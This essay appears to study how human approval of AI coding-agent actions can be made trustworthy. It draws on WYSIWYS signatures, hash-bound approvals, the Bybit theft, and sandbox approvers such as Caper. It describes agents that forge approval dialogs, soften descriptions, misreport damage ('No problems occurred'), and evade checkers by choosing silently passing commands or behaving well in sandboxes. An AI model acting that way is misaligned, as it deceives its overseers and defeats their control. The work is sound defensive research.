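Some programs can report what they would do before they do it. With the option `-n`, `git clean` lists the files it would delete without deleting them. Terraform, a program that sets up cloud servers and databases from a written configuration, prints a plan that ends in a line such as `Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.` This line can surprise someone who expected a simple update, because Terraform can make some changes only by destroying a resource and creating a new one. An agent might in good faith describe such a change as "Update the database settings", and the approver would first learn from the plan that the old database would be destroyed.

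In the customer example, the simplest preview is a query that counts the matching rows:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2024-01-01';`

This returns 41,200. But the preview and the deletion are separate commands, and a careless agent might type 2014 in one and 2024 in the other, so it's better for software to generate the preview from the deletion command. A more accurate preview runs the real deletion inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel. The software counts the deleted rows and then cancels the transaction. On a busy database, other programs may have to wait until the preview ends.

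A preview can be wrong, because a dry-run option often runs different code from the real run. A home-made script may even ignore a dry-run option it doesn't recognise and make the changes for real. For some actions, a preview can show only part of the effect. Software can list the recipients of an email in advance, but it can't show what they will do after reading it.

A preview can also become outdated before the command runs. Terraform lets a user save a plan and later apply exactly that plan, but it rejects the plan if Terraform's record of the infrastructure has changed since. Few other tools that an agent is likely to use have anything comparable built in.

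### Who produces the display

So far the prompt has displayed the real command. If the agent instead writes the whole prompt, with a description on one line and a command on the next, the command's fixed-width font and punctuation make it look like evidence, but it is only the agent's own account, just as the description is.

A careless agent might retype the command and leave out a condition. An approval-seeking agent might shorten it "for readability" to `DELETE FROM customers ...`. Checkmarx demonstrated that a deceptive agent can forge the whole dialog.

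The remedy is to have the program that executes the operation generate the display, instead of the agent. That program already has the exact command, so it can show the approver the same text it sends to the shell. It should compute the diff from the file on disk, because the agent's copy may be out of date, and build the resource list from its own queries. The agent still chooses the command, though, and a command's effect may not be clear from its text.

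### What you see is what you sign

Engineers met this problem earlier with digital signatures. To sign a file, the signer's computer combines it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed. The check shows that someone applied the key to that file, but not what the key's owner saw on the screen. A system in which signers see exactly what they are signing has the property known since the late 1990s as "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS.

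Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002), in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, tested whether a signature on a file amounts to approval of the document. They describe a manager who signs an employee's expense form and passes it to the payments office. If the form displays small sums to the manager and large ones to the payments office, the office receives a valid signature on expenses the manager would have refused. They made Word, Excel, PDF and email documents whose displayed content changed with circumstances such as the date. Several signing products still reported the signatures as valid, while others resisted many of the attempts. They say they stopped their own university from deploying a "fatally flawed" system.

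*Breaking the Specification* (2021) describes a certified PDF contract in which an attacker could raise the amount from $100 to $100,000 without the victim being able to detect the change.

Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that the slogan is wrong as it stands, since nobody sees the bits they sign. A signer sees one possible presentation of them. They restate the requirement as

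F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

where F_S is the series of transformations that turns the file into what the signer sees, F_V is the series that turns it into what the verifier sees, and ≡ means that the two results have the same meaning. The relation has to hold whenever the verifier looks and whatever software the verifier uses. The two displays needn't look identical. A faxed order is still a valid order if the print is rough but legible.

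The approver's understanding of a command has to match what the computer will do with it, and showing the approver the exact command doesn't guarantee this. If the agent had written the date as `01/02/2024`, an American approver would take it to mean 2 January, but a database that expects the day first would interpret it as 1 February and also delete customers who last ordered in January.

Kain and colleagues considered several remedies, including document formats that don't allow changeable content and signing tools that refuse documents containing it. They wondered whether users would accept such static documents. *Robust WYSIWYS* (Josang and Alfayyadh, 2008) proposes a method that applies directly only to plain ASCII text, meaning unaccented letters, digits and basic punctuation. Agents have an advantage here because most commands are already plain text.

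An accurate display is no use, though, if hostile software controls the screen. Josang and Alfayyadh consider signing on a general-purpose computer untrustworthy in principle, because establishing that the machine is sound is extremely difficult. *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures* (2000) likewise says that mathematics "cannot bridge the gap between me and my computer".

The usual answer is a trusted display, a screen that the suspect software can't draw on. Some banks and makers of cryptocurrency wallets supply small devices with their own screen and buttons. An agent that runs in a terminal with its user's permissions may be able to write to the window where the prompt appears, so a prompt on the user's phone is safer. Weng applies this idea to agents and calls it "consent integrity". A separate program displays each action based on what it intercepts and ignores the agent's account.

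### Binding the approval to the operation

Even if the display is perfect, the operation could change between approval and execution. A cryptographic hash guards against this. SHA-256, for example, turns any text into a fixed-length number, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same text always gives the same number, changing one character gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a number.

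UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, sets out a procedure based on this. For the customer database it would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent proposes the deletion. Separate software writes it down as a fixed record that contains the command, the database's address, the expected count of 41,200 and the customers' identifiers.
2. The software checks that the named objects exist and that the agent may request this operation at all, and then computes the record's hash.
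3. The trusted display presents the record. If the approver says yes, the software stores an approval that contains the hash, the approver's identity, an expiry time and a random number that works only once.
4. Immediately before execution, the software recomputes the hash from the operation it is about to run. It refuses to continue if the hash differs, the approval has expired or the random number has already served.
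5. The software checks that the facts in the record still hold, for instance that 41,200 rows still match.
6. It runs the deletion and writes a receipt that sets the predicted effects beside the observed ones.

Comparing hashes stops anyone from substituting another command after approval. The random number stops the agent from reusing an approval to run the same deletion again. In the slides' example, an approval also expires after 15 minutes.

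Rechecking the facts catches a change that a hash of the command alone would miss. Suppose a colleague imports 9,000 old customer records from a newly acquired company ten minutes after the approver clicked yes. The command and its hash are unchanged, but the command would now delete 50,200 records.

The recheck also blocks some actions that the approver would still accept. If one inactive customer places an order during those ten minutes, the count drops to 41,199 and the software has to request approval again. A designer could instead limit the approval to "at most 41,200 rows, all of them on this list", which allows for the new order and still excludes the import. Each fact added to an approval's conditions makes it more likely that a harmless change will void it, so it seems best to include facts that would change the approver's answer.

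Under the slides' proposal, most actions would not need the full procedure. An agent could read files and run tests automatically. Sending email or deploying software would need approval of the exact operation, and deleting data would need either two people or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks and logging.

UT Austin uses the Replit deletion as its main example, noting that no human saw the exact change to the database before it ran and that the agent's own account was the only record of what had happened. According to the slides, the command was `npm run db:push`. Binding an approval to that command would have guaranteed that nothing else ran, but few approvers could have told from it which records it would affect.

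### A legal precedent in payments

EU law already requires this kind of binding for electronic payments, under the name "dynamic linking" (Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389). The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and must generate an authentication code that is specific to both and becomes invalid if either changes.

Someone who authorises €300 to a plumber therefore gets a code that works only for €300 to that plumber. If malicious software then changes the account, the code no longer works. The article also requires the provider to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information on the payer's screen. Without this protection, the software could change the account before the bank generated the code, and the payer would approve the wrong payee with a valid code. The regulation does not prescribe a technology. According to EU Monitor,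 its recitals mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for the codes.

Batches raise the same difficulty as the 824-page diff. A company that pays 3,000 salaries at once can't expect anyone to read 3,000 names on a phone. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* says that the payer should be able to check the list of payees if they wish, while the provider must link the code to every payee on it. An agent's prompt could do the same, with the total on the screen, the full list one click away, and a hash that covers every customer's identifier whether or not anyone reads the list.

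For batches, however, the article mentions only the total amount and the payees. Read literally, it would allow a change that moved €1,000 from one employee's pay to another's, because the total and the payees would stay the same. A bank would probably bind the whole file in practice, but a designer who copies the rule for agents should bind each item.

The precedent is encouraging, but payments are an easy case. Two fields cover most of what a payer needs to know, and the payer usually chose both, so a wrong value stands out. An agent's operation might need a dozen fields, and its approver generally didn't choose the steps. An approver who had no number in mind can't tell whether 41,200 is the right number of rows.

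### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*.

The money was in a cold wallet, which stays disconnected from the internet, and several people had to sign to move it. They reviewed transactions on the website of a company called Safe and signed on Ledger hardware devices. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that attackers had altered the website through a Safe developer's computer. The page displayed a legitimate transfer while a different transaction went to the signing device. According to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, at least three signers had to approve, and the transaction they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet.

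Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. He said afterwards that he hadn't verified the data on the hardware device before signing, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. It isn't clear how much he would have learned by checking. The law firm Mishcon de Reya defines blind signing as authorising a transaction without seeing its full details, whether for convenience or because the interface can't display them. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that blind signatures played a part in the theft. American Banker suggested that a more thorough review might have exposed the fraud. An expert with enough time might have spotted it, but a safeguard that depends on people decoding raw transaction data before a routine transfer will eventually fail.

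Bybit had much of what the signature literature recommends. The signatures covered exactly the transaction that ran, so nobody swapped anything after the signing. The signing devices were separate from the altered website. But the attackers controlled the screen that showed the readable description, and the trustworthy screens on the signing devices showed nothing that the signers could readily use. Requiring several people to approve did not help, because CertiK reports Zhou as saying that all the signers saw the same false page. Two-person approval for an agent's deletions would have the same weakness if both people relied on one description.

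### Clear signing

Clear signing shows signers a readable description of a transaction on their own device instead of raw data. Ledger says in its *ERC-7730 standard* that it introduced the approach in 2023. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a proposed standard a year before the Bybit theft. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced on 12 May that wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation had launched it as an open standard to end blind signing. The foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, now looks after the registry.

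The registry holds descriptors, files that specify how to display the transactions of a particular contract (a program on the blockchain). A common instruction to transfer tokens, for example, begins with the characters `a9059cbb`, followed by a long string for the recipient and the amount. With a descriptor, the wallet can display this as a transfer and label the values "recipient" and "amount". The wallet fetches the descriptor when the user is about to sign, and fills in the values from the transaction. With a suitable descriptor, Bybit's signers could have seen, on a screen that the altered website didn't control, that they were changing the wallet's contract.

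Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-7730* expects each application's developers to write the descriptor, because they know best how people will use the contract. The stated goal of lcastillo-ledger's original proposal, *EIP-7730*, was to let contract developers "define & control" what their users encounter. A dishonest developer could therefore write a reassuring descriptor for a harmful contract, and the trade publication Catenaa warns that a well-formed but misleading descriptor could still fool users. Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits* describes the intended defence, in which independent reviewers attest to a descriptor's accuracy and each wallet chooses which reviewers to rely on.

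This is still much better than prose that an agent writes for each action. A descriptor is written before the transaction, and everyone sees the same text, so reviewers have time to examine it. The makers of an agent's tools could write similar fixed templates. A database tool might use "Delete {count} rows from {table} on {server}", with the software filling in the values. The agent then couldn't soften the verb or leave out the count.

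Coverage is the harder problem. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* calls extending the standard to millions of contracts and dozens of wallets "non-trivial". Adoption is voluntary. Ledger's *ERC-7730 quick reference* lists version 1 as in use and version 2 as still in draft.

Clear signing also does not stop attackers from altering the website. The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing a Trillion Dollar Security grant for WEBCAT* (August 2026) announced funding for a tool that lets a browser check a site's code against the version its developers published. The tool might have helped Bybit, unless the attackers, who already had access to a developer's computer, could also have published their own version of the code.

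Coverage is even harder for agents. A contract has a fixed set of functions that its developer can describe in advance, but an agent with shell access can write a new forty-line script, for which no template exists, and ask to run it.

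## Why a command's text may not reveal its effect

Wu and colleagues, who built an approval system called Caper, give the example of `make clean && make`, which is harmless in one project folder and destroys the source code in another. `make clean` runs whatever commands are listed under the name `clean` in a file called the Makefile. One folder's Makefile deletes only `build/`, while the other's deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the code and its history.

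A trusted display that reproduced the command exactly would show the approver the same text in both folders. This is called indirection, where the effect depends on something the command uses, such as a script or a configuration file, rather than on the command's own text.

The agent may know no more about the command's effect than the approver does. If it never opened the Makefile, "Remove build files and recompile" is an honest description in both folders, even though the command deletes the whole project in one of them.

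### Forms of indirection

Indirection comes in several forms, which differ mainly in how much work it takes to find out what will happen.

| Form | What the approver sees | What determines the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Script | `./run.sh` | The lines of the script |
| Build file | `make go` | The entry called `go` in the Makefile |
| Chain of calls | `make go` | A script at the end of a series of files that call one another |
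| Compiled program | `./tool` | Machine code, perhaps with no readable source |
| Encoded text | A long string of letters and digits | The command that the string decodes to |

An approver can check a short script by opening one more file. Following a chain of files takes more patience, and reading a compiled program takes skills that few approvers have. With encoded text, the prompt displays the whole operation, but in a form a person can't read.

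Commands that build or install software often run code written by strangers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a program in the Rust language. If the program depends on a malicious package, the build can read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, and change the settings of the user's shell. The approval prompt would show only `cargo build`.

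One study analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files. Filters that judged a command's text instead of its effect contributed to 52 of the incidents, and uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31. Most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, so the counts don't show how often such misuse happens. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent announced that "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Requiring plain language can't make an agent's description accurate if the agent doesn't know what its command did.

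An agent can also reach the same goal through many different commands, the subject of Chen and Lin's *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026). A list of forbidden commands will therefore have gaps.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No software can work out the effect of every command by reading everything the command calls on. It could do so for the Makefile by opening the file and finding the line that deletes `src/`, but it can't do so for every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. His theorem states that if some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

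Deleting the `customers` table is such a property. Suppose someone owned a perfect checker for it. They could take any program P and write a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs P in a simulation, where P can't touch the real database.
2. If P ever finishes, it deletes the `customers` table.

The new program deletes the table if and only if P eventually stops. The perfect checker could therefore determine whether any given P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist.

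The theorem only rules out a checker that handles every program. A checker can still be right about a particular script, and most scripts that agents run are short and routine. Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007), a set of lecture slides, lists "restricted systems and conservative approximations" as the ways people cope in practice.

A database tool that offers only fixed forms, such as "Delete {count} rows from {table}", is a restricted system. The agent can't give it an arbitrary program, so the effects of its commands are much easier to work out. A conservative checker accepts any program but has a third answer, "don't know", and answers "harmless" only when it can establish that. Its usefulness depends on how often it has to answer "don't know", because a checker that always did so would never be wrong but would be useless.

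The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from running a program and watching what it does. Software can run a command in a disposable copy of the project, stop it after ten minutes, and record everything the command did there. The software can't determine from that record what the command would do next week or with other files.

In the example of the two project folders, the approver's problem is missing information, which has little to do with the theorem. An approver who sees only `make clean && make` hasn't seen the Makefile and can't work out its contents by studying the command. This problem is simpler than undecidability and probably much more common.

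### Warning about what nobody can inspect

Weng built a conservative checker for approval prompts as part of the design for consent integrity, the agent version of "what you see is what you sign". The design has four conditions for every consequential action:

1. **Truthful rendering.** A trusted program works out what to display from the action itself and ignores the agent's account.
2. **Faithfulness.** The display includes every fact that matters for security, even if the command is encoded. These facts are network connections and their destinations, running downloaded code, reading passwords or keys, irreversible destruction, gaining extra privileges, and writing outside the workspace.
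3. **Trusted path.** The agent can't draw over the display or answer in the user's place.
4. **Binding to execution.** The approval covers that action and no other.

No checker can be faithful for every program, so Weng requires the prompt to present an action as uninspectable or high-risk if the checker can't classify it. A user who reads "uninspectable" still doesn't know what the action will do, but knows that nobody has checked its effect.

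Weng's prototype is about 500 lines of Python. It strips padding from a command and decodes encoded text, through several layers if necessary. When a command runs a script, it reads the script too. It also tracks where files came from, so if the agent downloads a file and later runs it, the prompt warns that the command executes code from the network.

The prototype fully explained 17 of the 22 malicious cases that Weng wrote and marked the other 5 as uninspectable, so none passed silently. Weng advises against relying on this result because the same person wrote the cases and the checker, and because an earlier version also had no silent passes on its own cases but missed common abuses.

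The better test uses 1,330 commands that Weng generated from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype reported a specific danger in 405 of them and marked another 792 as uninspectable. The remaining 133, or 10.0%, passed without a warning.

Not all of those 133 commands would do harm. Of them, 85 wrote to a scratch folder such as `/tmp`, 8 did something basic such as creating a directory, and 19 wrote files inside the project that would matter only if a later command used them. The other 21, or 1.6% of the total, used a harmful feature of an otherwise harmless tool, such as a text editor.

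The 10.0% figure is little help in estimating how many of a careless agent's errors would get through, because those errors aren't drawn from a catalogue of abuses. A deceptive agent that knew the design could succeed nearly 100% of the time by always choosing one of the 21 commands.

### One trust list behind both error rates

Weng also ran the prototype on 28,798 commands for 6,503 tools from tldr-pages, a community collection of examples of normal use. The prototype marked 87.0% of the commands as uninspectable, and 4.1% passed without a prompt.

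The prototype therefore asked about 95.9% of ordinary commands and flagged 90.0% of the abusive ones. An approver would have learned almost nothing from seeing a prompt appear. The two collections cover different tools, and some ordinary commands deserve a prompt, so the difference in rates doesn't mean that the checker is less likely to flag a command because it is abusive.

Both error rates depend on a single list of trusted tools. The checker lets a command run without a prompt if its tool is on the list and the checker finds no specific danger, and it marks the command as uninspectable if the tool isn't on the list. All 133 silent passes used a trusted tool, and the checker marked 83.4% of the ordinary commands as uninspectable only because their tool wasn't on the list.

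If Weng emptied the list, the silent passes would disappear, but the small share of ordinary commands that now run without a prompt would trigger one. If Weng instead added every tool, most of the needless warnings would disappear, but many of the 792 abusive commands that the prototype had marked as uninspectable would run without a warning. In the worst case, silent passes would rise from 133 to 925, about 70% of the total. Adding one tool has the same two effects on a smaller scale, because the checker allows tools by name, and a tool's name is the same in ordinary and abusive commands.

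Better rules can help without changing the list. Silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0% after Weng expanded the prototype's rules to detect more writes outside the workspace and more attempts to read credentials, and to examine commands nested inside other commands. Weng calls the result a defence "on a treadmill" and still doubts that a checker that only reads commands and files can escape the trade-off.

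The 87.0% figure is probably too high for everyday work. The collection weights rare tools as heavily as common ones, but agents run commands like `ls` and `git status` constantly. A designer could remove a large share of the prompts by trusting a few dozen such tools. Even so, a rate close to 87.0% would soon tire an approver.

The guarantee depends on two parts that Weng assumes but didn't build. These are total mediation, which means that every command, network request and file write goes through the checker, and a trusted path to the user. The prototype binds approvals to actions with a hash, and it refused all three attempts to swap the command after approval. But an agent with another way to run commands wouldn't need to swap anything. Weng also leaves open whether people would understand an accurate prompt.

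### Running the command before deciding

A checker could also run the command somewhere its changes can be undone, then look at what changed. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent gets a summary of the files it created, changed or deleted, and can go back to an earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before it allows access to sensitive files.

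A test of YoloFS used 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran the harmful command in 10 of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. In one of those, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent remarked on the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. The user could still have rejected the changes.

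Caper leaves the judgment to a separate language model, the approver. When the agent proposes a command, Caper saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment where the agent works. It then runs the command there with the network switched off and records the command's requests to the operating system to open files, start programs or connect to other computers. The agent doesn't get the output yet.

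A raw record of this kind is mostly noise and has a median size of 62.5 KB per command. Caper reduces it to an effects report with a median size of 0.9 KB. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to the network, output, and reads of passwords or keys. It includes a diff for small text files. It also links output and connections to the files the same program had read earlier, and counts the events it leaves out.

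In one task, the agent proposed running `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which sounds like it checks the software the project depends on. According to the report, the script had read `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords, and had tried to connect to three outside addresses. The approver blocked the command.

When the approver allows a command, Caper keeps the new state and passes the output to the agent. When the approver blocks a command, Caper restores the snapshot and passes the reason to the agent, so that the agent can try something safer. In another task, `make migrate` was supposed to update a database but also deleted three of its tables. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the script that did the update.

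Caper avoids a weakness of dry runs, which may use different code from the real run. By the time a command is allowed, it has already run, so there is no second run that could turn out differently. The sandbox adds about half a second to each allowed command, and the approver's decision typically takes about three seconds.

### Results on realistic projects

Wu and colleagues tested Caper partly on the benchmark from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It has 716 tasks, each with a working project folder and a reasonable request. In 289 of them, an attacker has planted malicious instructions in the project's files or in a tool's output. Another 186 have no attacker, but the agent can choose a dangerous way of doing the job. In the other 241, something in the folder makes the request itself dangerous, such as a warning in a README file or a sign that the database belongs to the live product.

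Rule-based software checks each run for harmful commands and changes. A language model then checks for harm the software missed, but it can't overrule a violation the software found. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did harm in 54.7% of the runs that counted. When there was no attacker, the models together did harm in 68.3% of the runs that counted. Tasks with warnings in the folder had the highest rate, 82.5%.

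As these last tasks show, resetting a test database and resetting a live one can produce the same list of changes, so the approver needs the request and the surrounding facts as well as the effects report. Caper's approver receives the report, the user's task and the conversation so far.

Wu and colleagues ran a model called GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent on the 682 tasks that need only a shell. With no approver, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm. Five approvers that judged text reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%, and Caper reduced it to 6.7%. The researchers had first corrected the benchmark's rules, which sometimes counted a command as harmful when the agent had only searched for its name. Under the original rules, Caper still did best, with 9.0% of tasks ending in harm, compared with 16.0% for the next best approver.

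These rates aren't comparable with those from Hu and colleagues, who exclude runs in which the agent failed to do the job. Both groups tested DeepSeek-V3.2 without an approver, and it did harm in 79.6% of runs by one group's count and 52.7% by the other's.

Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of these tasks. The agent safely finished 48.6% of them with Caper, compared with 57.4% when it had no approver. Some of the blocks must have been right, since harm fell by two thirds. But the benchmark has no harmless version of each task, so we can't use it to tell how many blocks were mistaken.

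### Dangerous tasks and their harmless twins

To measure false blocks, Wu and colleagues built a second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 of Zhong and colleagues' projects. In each task, the agent receives a request to do something ordinary by running a particular tool, which also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. The researchers put these destructive operations in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program, producing 102 dangerous tasks.

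Each dangerous task is paired with a harmless one that has the same request, command and project files, and differs only in the code inside the tool. If an approver blocks the command in the harmless task, that is unambiguously a false block. The labels seem sound, since two language models that were given the complete code and all the changes classified every task correctly.

| Approver | Dangerous tasks harmed | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Twins blocked |
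|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 17.6% | n/a |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | 22.5% | n/a |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, and it blocked the same share of their twins. An approver can't become more accurate, only stricter or more lenient, if it can't see the difference between two tasks.

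The 62.7% figure needs some care because Wu and colleagues ran the auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier, rather than Anthropic's own models. They also designed the tasks so that a command's text would not reveal its effect. Anthropic reports that the auto mode misses 17% of real cases of agents overstepping their instructions. The fairest comparison is with Caper running inside Claude Code with the same agent and approving model, which reduced the harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

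The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS, which leaves the final decision to a person who has a list of the changes. The test had no such person. The agent reversed its changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it reversed nothing. It is hard to guess how many of the remaining cases a tired user would catch.

### Predicted and observed effects

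Predicting the command's effects with a model would take fewer resources than running the command in a sandbox. Wu and colleagues tried this with the same approver. Before the command ran, a model read it and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep, and wrote down the effects it predicted.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks harmed | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
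| Dialogue and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, with observed effects but no diff | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Harm remained in 4 tasks when the approver was given predicted effects and in 8 when it was given observed effects. But with predicted effects it blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins, compared with one when it was given observed effects. A developer would probably soon switch off an approver that blocked harmless work that often.

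Wu and colleagues attribute the false blocks to uncertainty, since a prediction leaves the approver unsure whether the harm will happen. This is easy to believe for compiled programs, which the predicting model couldn't read, and the approver blocked every harmless one. But it also blocked 46.2% of the twins whose tool was a short, readable script. Rice's theorem can't explain those blocks, because anyone could have worked out what the script did by reading it. The approver seems to have distrusted the prediction even when it was likely to be right.

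The contents of the report also mattered. Without the diff, harmful overwrites rose from 3 to 10 because the approver learned only that a file's size had changed. Harmful deletions barely changed. When a weaker model acted as approver, reporting observed effects reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, since accurate evidence is of limited use to an approver that misjudges it.

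When the approver received only the command and its observed effects, harm was 1.0% and there were no false blocks. When it also received the conversation, harm rose to 7.8%. Perhaps something in the conversation made the damage seem acceptable, which would be a reason to keep the agent's account away from the approver. The evidence is weak, though, because the results differ by only seven tasks and each system ran each task once. An approver without the conversation also wouldn't see the user's request, so it couldn't tell a deletion the user wanted from one nobody asked for.

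### What one run in a sandbox can miss

Caper's report describes a single run, and a program whose behaviour depends on the date, chance or its environment may do something else the next time. This is a modest problem with a careless agent, because accidental harm rarely depends on whether the approver is watching.

An agent that deceives is harder to guard against. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write code that behaves well in a sandbox or delays the harm, put text in the report to sway the approver, or spread the damage over several commands that each seem innocent. Neither benchmark contains an adversary that adapts to Caper. Some of the tasks from Hu and colleagues include planted instructions, but they were not written with Caper in mind. The low rates of harm are therefore evidence about how Caper handles mistakes and fixed traps, but not about how it would fare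 against an opponent that had studied it.

Caper also checks only shell commands. If an agent overwrites a configuration file with its editing tool, approval depends on the text of the edit, though that text shows the change directly.

Effects outside the container are the largest gap. Caper can restore files, but it can't undo an email or a payment, so it cuts off the network while the command runs. The customer database in the constructed example would normally be on another machine. If an agent ran the deletion under Caper, the report would list a failed attempt to connect to the database server, but not the 41,200 customers. To learn that number before approving the deletion, someone would have to give the sandbox a copy of the database, or run the deletion on the server in a transaction and roll it back.

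## Whether approvers read and understand what they are shown

Suppose the server did run the deletion in a transaction, and the prompt showed the correct figure of 41,200 customers' records. The approver could still click "Allow" without reading the prompt. They could read it and misunderstand, perhaps because they took "records" to mean log entries. Or they could understand it but approve a deletion nobody wanted, because they didn't compare it with the owner's request, which was only for faster searches.

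An approver may not pay attention to a request, may not understand it, or may misjudge whether the action fits the task. These failures need different remedies. Showing fewer prompts might improve attention, but it won't help someone who can't read a database command. Even a perfectly worded explanation won't help someone who has forgotten what the agent was supposed to be doing.

### Android permissions

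Research on warnings treats reading a message and understanding it as separate steps. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) applied a model in which a person has to notice a warning, then understand it, then believe it, and then care about it before it can change what they do.

When Felt and colleagues studied Android permissions, phones listed an app's permissions just before the user installed it. The researchers surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Laboratory participants did better, with 24% showing a competent but imperfect understanding.

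The permissions were short English phrases, so replacing code with words isn't enough to make people understand what they are approving. The 3% figure comes from a strict test, though, which checked, for example, whether people knew that permission to read a calendar doesn't include permission to edit it. The display also left out the fact that any app could view and edit the user's photos without asking for permission. The researchers discovered this afterwards, and it changed the correct answer to one of their questions.

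These percentages don't apply to agents. An Android user saw the permission list once per app, while an agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day. The person answering is also often a professional developer.

### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skimmed them. Respondents also reported checking the named file (31.8%), focusing on the command or title (25.2%), and approving by default (20.6%). The shares add up to 159%, so many people must have chosen several answers, and the same person may well read some requests carefully and skim others.

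All of these are self-reports, and respondents probably overstate how careful they are. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, over 20 points more than said they read the requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

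Approvers pay more attention to some requests than others, with good reason. Among respondents, 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. But they can only give deletions this scrutiny if they recognize them. The command `make clean` doesn't look like a deletion, and an approver who sees "Tidy up stale customer entries" at the top of a prompt may decide that the `DELETE` underneath isn't worth reading.

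Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard and how quickly they approved actions.

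Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands. This may be because diffs give people something worth inspecting, or because careful people inspect both diffs and commands.

### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively.

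Approvers may read and understand what they are shown, but their approval rate alone can't establish it. If 30 of 1,000 requests deserve a refusal, a perfect approver refuses those 30 and has an approval rate of 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random without reading any has the same rate, but on average catches only about one of the bad requests. To tell the two approvers apart, we'd need to know which requests each refused.

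Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This shows that users are willing to say no. But a plan is a proposal for how to do the work, and users can reasonably want a different approach even when nothing in the plan is dangerous.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The model that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

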